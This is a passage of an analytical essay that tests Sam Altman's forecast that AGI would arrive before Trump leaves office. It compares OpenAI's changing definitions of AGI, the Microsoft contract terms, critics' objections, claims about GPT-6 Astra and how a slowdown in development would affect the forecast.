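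They probably never got the chance. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and the new terms run to fixed dates instead. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied.

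Greg Brockman confirmed this in September, in the briefing where he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) replied that AGI had become a marketing term. Removing the trigger makes any declaration by OpenAI weaker evidence that AGI has been achieved. Before April 2026, an announcement of AGI would have cost Microsoft money, so Microsoft had good reason to dispute a weak claim. OpenAI can now announce AGI without having to convince a panel or compensate Microsoft.

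### AGI and superintelligence

In December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would "matter much less" than people think. He explained that AGI could get built and the world would mostly carry on as before, with faster growth, through "a long continuation" to superintelligence. TIME noted that for Altman the main difference between AGI and superintelligence seems to be the ability to speed up scientific discovery.

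The remark is hard to reconcile with the Charter definition. If AI outperformed people at most economically valuable work, employers would have reason to replace or reorganize much of their workforce, and few people would describe the result as the world going on "in mostly the same way". Altman could answer that AGI would take time to spread through the economy, because companies take years to change how they work and there might not be enough chips to run it everywhere at once. Slow adoption would explain why little changed in the first year or two, but not why AGI should matter *much* less than people think. The remark fits the idea of AGI as a remote engineer better, since society could absorb a very good artificial programmer without great upheaval, at least for a time.

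Altman placed superintelligence later than AGI. In September 2024 he wrote that it might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is early 2030 and three thousand is late 2032, both after Trump leaves office. Judging the AGI forecast by whether AI has transformed science would therefore hold Altman to a prediction he didn't make. But if AGI means only a very good programmer, he can't use his promises about superintelligence to show how much the forecast matters.

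### One system, four answers

A hypothetical AI works as an excellent remote programmer and earns its maker $20 billion a year. It takes on projects lasting several weeks and needs no more supervision than a senior engineer. It is mediocre at most other jobs, and it cannot run a laboratory because it is bad at planning experiments and can't handle equipment.

| Standard | What someone would have to observe | Result for the programmer |
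|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with little supervision | Not AGI |
| Five levels | Which descriptions the system fits; no level is marked as AGI | Level 3, and arguably level 4 for software |
| Remote engineer | An employer hires it and it performs like a great engineer | "AGI-ish" |
| 2023 Microsoft criterion, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in total for early investors, plus a Charter-style test | Not AGI; the money alone could take five years |

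An AI system that excels only at programming does not meet the Charter's definition of AGI because programming, though well paid, is a small part of all work. It is an Agent on OpenAI's five levels. It might also count as an Innovator if it invents new algorithms, but a biologist who needed help with experiments would disagree. It passes Altman's hiring test unless "great" means better than every human engineer.

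If the $20 billion a year is all profit and all of it goes to the early investors, they reach $100 billion after five years. Even if the system had gone on sale on the day of the interview, the total would be only about $80 billion when Trump's term ends. If the $20 billion is revenue and three quarters of it pays for computing and staff, the profit is $5 billion a year and reaching $100 billion takes twenty years. A board that looked only for the "ability" to generate the total might be satisfied much sooner, but according to The Decoder's account, the system would still fail the other half of the criterion.

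If this programmer were the most capable AI in the world in January 2029, Altman could say that his forecast had come true by a definition that he or OpenAI had given, but a critic could say that it had not by the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

### Does Altman move the goalposts?

Keegan wrote that Altman "admits to moving the goalposts", but the words he quoted don't quite support that. Altman admitted that he had no precise answer to how capable or autonomous AGI must be, and someone can be vague about a threshold without changing it. Supporting the charge would require evidence that Altman or OpenAI replaced one standard with another when it suited them.

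OpenAI and Altman have used different tests for AGI. The Charter's wording stayed the same, but OpenAI added a profit test for Microsoft, which made AGI harder to reach, and Altman suggested a hiring test to a journalist, which made it easier. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term", but two months later OpenAI signed a contract in which revenue and research rights depended on the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out this contradiction. It also criticized a newer goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, because Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" when the time came. In 2026 Altman published new principles for the company, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change from the 2018 Charter as "less AGI".

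OpenAI called the first AGI "just a point along a continuum of intelligence" in 2023, as TIME noted, so one part of the charge is overstated. The Decoder treated a March 2025 post as the moment when OpenAI gave up the idea of AGI as a single milestone, because the company wrote there that it had once expected "a discontinuous moment" and now saw the first AGI as one point in a series. Altman's preference for treating AGI as a matter of degree was at least two years old by then, so he did not make it up to protect the forecast.

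The preference is also sensible, because one system that can only chat and another that can work alone for a week may both fall short of AGI, and anyone planning a business or a law needs to know which of them exists. A yes-or-no question misses that difference, and its answer may change only once, long after the practical effects have begun. Axios objected in 2024 that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI, in which case the companies had only moved their "hand-waving" to a new term. That objection applies less to a description like acting for several days, which someone can time.

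But the levels don't make Altman's forecast testable. He predicted AGI by a deadline, so it should be possible to say at the deadline whether he was right. He discussed the levels in the same interview, so he could have said that AI would probably reach level 4 before Trump left office, and given an example of an invention that would count.

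## Objections to the forecast and where it stands in December 2026

People objected to Altman's claims in early 2025 even though there was no agreed threshold for AGI. Some were responding to his essay *Reflections*, where he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, rather than to his more cautious forecast in the interview. An objection to the essay could be correct without showing that the forecast was wrong.

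### Whether AGI was a solved problem

TIME reported that Gary Marcus denied AGI was "basically a solved problem". Marcus was right, and the best evidence is Altman's own statement in a 2026 *Forbes* profile, reported in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, that reaching AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though not a big one. A breakthrough is something nobody yet knows how to make. If OpenAI still needed many of them in 2026, it did not know how to build AGI when Altman wrote the essay.

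The forecast required much less, because it could come true if somebody found the missing pieces at any time in four years. AI has improved quickly since Altman made it. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series that o3 passed, measures how well a model reasons about new situations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 66% with the test's standard harness (the set of tools around the model) and 99.9% with a more elaborate one, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). The 66% is the fairer figure for Astra by the "no custom work" standard that Altman applied to o3.

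Some researchers think important pieces are still missing. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quoted two who worked on AGI long before it was fashionable. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn much better from it. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. Both may be right without undermining the forecast, because the Charter defines AGI by performance at paid work. An AI that does a professional's work faster arguably outperforms that professional, however much text it needed to learn the job.

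### Uncertainty and robots

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI objected to the confidence of such claims. TIME reported that he thought it so uncertain whether today's hardware could support AGI that categorical declarations felt "ungrounded". His objection applies to Altman's statement "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" and to the headlines that changed "probably" to "will", but mostly not to the forecast itself, because "probably" isn't categorical. Suleyman wasn't neutral, since Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI reached AGI.

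His other worry, robotics, remains unresolved. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that robots would have their ChatGPT moment, when ordinary people start using them, in two to three years, as Long Yue reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. That would be between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Even then, robots would be at an early stage, because ChatGPT was popular well before AI could do much of anybody's job. If AGI has to outperform people at physical work too, Altman's estimate for robots makes it doubtful that AGI will arrive before Trump leaves office.

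### The need for capital

In *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, Futurism's Al-Sibai questioned the motive behind Altman's essay, observing that it suited a company whose business proposition was that it could build profitable AI if it got more money and computing power. To Al-Sibai, the essay sounded like part of a "steady drip of AGI investment pitches". Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers also regarded such talk from company leaders as marketing spin.

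OpenAI needed money, and Altman stood to gain a great deal if investors believed that AGI was less than four years away. TIME cited a reported projection that the company's annual losses could triple to $14 billion by 2026. Altman has since said that early in 2025 OpenAI worried whether revenue would keep up with its enormous purchases of computing power. Long Yue reported that it started consumer and media products partly to have a use for the chips if revenue grew slowly. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI also had to convert to a for-profit public benefit corporation by the end of 2025 to secure $20 billion from SoftBank.

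Altman's motive for making the forecast doesn't make it false, and may even have made it more likely to come true. Investors who expect AGI fund the purchase of chips, and more chips make AGI more likely. OpenAI's largest training run, which produced Astra, used more than 100,000 AI chips. OpenAI could hardly have paid for that without investors who believed something like the forecast.

Al-Sibai allowed that enough data centers might produce human-level AI, but thought it just as possible that progress would stall or was already leveling off. As of December 2026, these doubts about continued progress have held up poorly.

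### What Altman has said since

In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if there were no models able to do things that people cannot by 2030. That is later than the end of Trump's term, but he sounded more confident, even allowing for the extra time. A 60% chance of AGI over four years becomes about 75% over six at a constant monthly rate, while "very surprised" suggests 90% or more. He may have become more optimistic, but more likely he was describing an easier target, since chess programs already do things that people cannot.

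He also said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30 to 40% of the tasks in today's economy in the not very distant future (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). Even 40% would fall short of the "most" in the Charter's definition of AGI, though AI might be better than people at tasks employers had not yet given it.

When asked during a livestream on 28 October 2025 when AGI would happen, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and described AGI as a process lasting a number of years. He instead offered the goals of AI that works like a research intern within a year and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* gives a more exact date of September 2026 for the intern. March 2028 is ten months before Trump leaves office, so the schedule fits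 the forecast but leaves little time for delays if AGI requires more than an automated researcher.

Altman then began to speak as if AGI had already been built. On the Big Technology Podcast in late 2025, he suggested agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to a definition of superintelligence. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said, as quoted by Windows Central. He sounded more serious in a 2026 *Forbes* profile, saying "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told *Forbes* that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Techmeme cites the profile's author, Richard Nieva, as the source for both statements to *Forbes*.

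By July, Altman was again describing AGI as still to come, though "very close", according to Long Yue's account of the podcast on which he discussed robots. On another podcast that month he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. People usually expect self-improving AI to arrive with AGI or after it, so the two remarks are hard to reconcile.

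In August Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had made one forecasting mistake. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he expected it to upend the software industry quickly, but he underestimated the inertia of companies and people. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), he said that even he still clicks through his email and copies and pastes, although he has access to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. This mistake was about how fast people adopt AI, not how fast it improves, so it doesn't count directly against his AGI forecast, but it does show that he has been too optimistic before.

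At the end of August, the Japanese site Ledge.ai (2026) reported that Altman expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that could be called AGI. That would be two years ahead of the original deadline, but outsiders cannot examine an internal system. Ledge.ai also reported that Astra was already as capable as a research intern. If so, OpenAI met its intern goal on time, though by its own judgment and without a published test.

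Days later Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In less than a year he had described AGI as built, nearly built, months away and irrelevant. The January 2025 forecast, which had a hedge and a deadline, is still more useful than most of what he has said about AGI since.

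### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman went further than Altman at the briefing for Astra on 3 September. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He guessed that in a few years people would date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Forlini reported that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

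Brockman avoided calling this a formal declaration. He described AGI as a "spiritual concept", much as Altman had called his own claim "spiritual" when he withdrew it. Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. The company got most of the publicity of a declaration without having to defend one. Siegler predicted that every headline would carry the "AGI era" quote but that nothing would change overnight.

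Astra can do a wide range of office work. In OpenAI's examples, it lays out a circuit board, drafts a tax return from a wage statement and formats a legal contract. It also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Axios cautioned that nobody yet knew how well it would handle such tasks in the real world without critical errors.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", but Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, the test Brockman was celebrating, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but his standard is matching all human cognitive abilities. The Charter's standard is only most valuable work,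 and a person can be an excellent tax adviser while being bad at children's puzzles. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, rejected the claim, arguing that no definition of AGI is stable enough to test it against.

Another objection is that AGI already existed when Altman made his forecast. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already general, because they could do tasks they had not been directly trained to do. Musser notes that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. If generality is enough, someone had already developed AGI under Biden, and the date Altman forecast was too late.

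### Other people's forecasts

Leaders of rival companies have been bolder than Altman. Dario Amodei of Anthropic believed that AI would beat people "in almost everything" by 2027, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That is a higher bar than the Charter's "most", and an earlier date than Altman's deadline. But Amodei also has to raise money for an AI company, so Futurism's objection applies to him as much as to Altman.

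The researchers in the survey that TIME cited in January 2025 had no such common interest, and they gave only a 10% chance that AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2027. Their estimate now mainly reflects opinion before models like Astra. Unlike Altman's forecast, it was also conditional on science continuing without interruption.

### How a slowdown could delay AGI

In September 2026, Altman joined other industry leaders in saying he would welcome slower development so that AI's capabilities don't "get ahead of alignment and monitoring", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He had already slowed parts of OpenAI's frontier research, and said that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", according to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. But he also told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much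 more capable models coming soon".

If AI companies slow down, the effect on the forecast depends on whether they delay releases or training. IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported Altman's view that companies may have to time releases according to their progress on safety. If "developed" means built, later releases would not affect the forecast, since a laboratory could have AGI and keep it in-house, but slower training would. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted less than four weeks in total and stopped only part of its work, so they probably caused little delay.

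A longer halt would substantially lower the chance of AGI during Trump's term, because only about 25 months remain. Suppose someone now gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in that time, spread evenly as before. If every developer stopped for six months, the chance would fall to about 50%, which is too low to say AGI would "probably" arrive. A one-year halt would reduce it to about 38%.

A halt of that kind looks unlikely under this president. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he describes AI as a race against China. Vice President JD Vance said the administration was concerned about the risks, but that companies begging for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse". If American laboratories alone slowed down, a developer elsewhere could still fulfill the forecast, because Altman did not say who would build AGI. If AGI is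 not developed by the deadline because everyone slowed down, the forecast will have failed, although Altman could fairly say that he had been right about the technology.

### The verdict under each meaning of AGI

The deadline has not passed, so "not met" in the table means only that AI had not met the standard by December 2026. If AI first met a standard after Trump took office, Altman's forecast has already come true by that standard.

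| Meaning of AGI | Evidence by December 2026 | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Charter definition, including physical work | Altman expects robots to catch on only between mid-2028 and mid-2029 | Not met, and doubtful by the deadline |
| Charter definition, computer work only | Astra can do a range of office tasks; evidence of how well it does them in practice is thin | Not shown, but could well come true in time |
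| Five levels | Astra's ability to operate a computer fits an Agent; its help with prime numbers arguably fits an Innovator | No verdict, because no level is marked as AGI |
| Remote engineer | Astra improved on OpenAI's earlier models at software engineering, but benchmarks don't test months of work in a team | Not shown, though "AGI-ish" is already defensible |
| 2023 profit criterion, about $100 billion | OpenAI did not expect its first profit until 2029 | Not met, and no longer in force |
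| All human cognitive abilities | Walsh expects Astra to fail at things an eight-year-old can do | Not met |
| Generality alone | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had it in 2023 | Met before Trump's term, so the forecast was wrong about the date |
| Whatever OpenAI's leaders call AGI | Brockman thinks AGI is here; Altman expected an internal system by the end of 2026 | Met for Brockman, pending for Altman |
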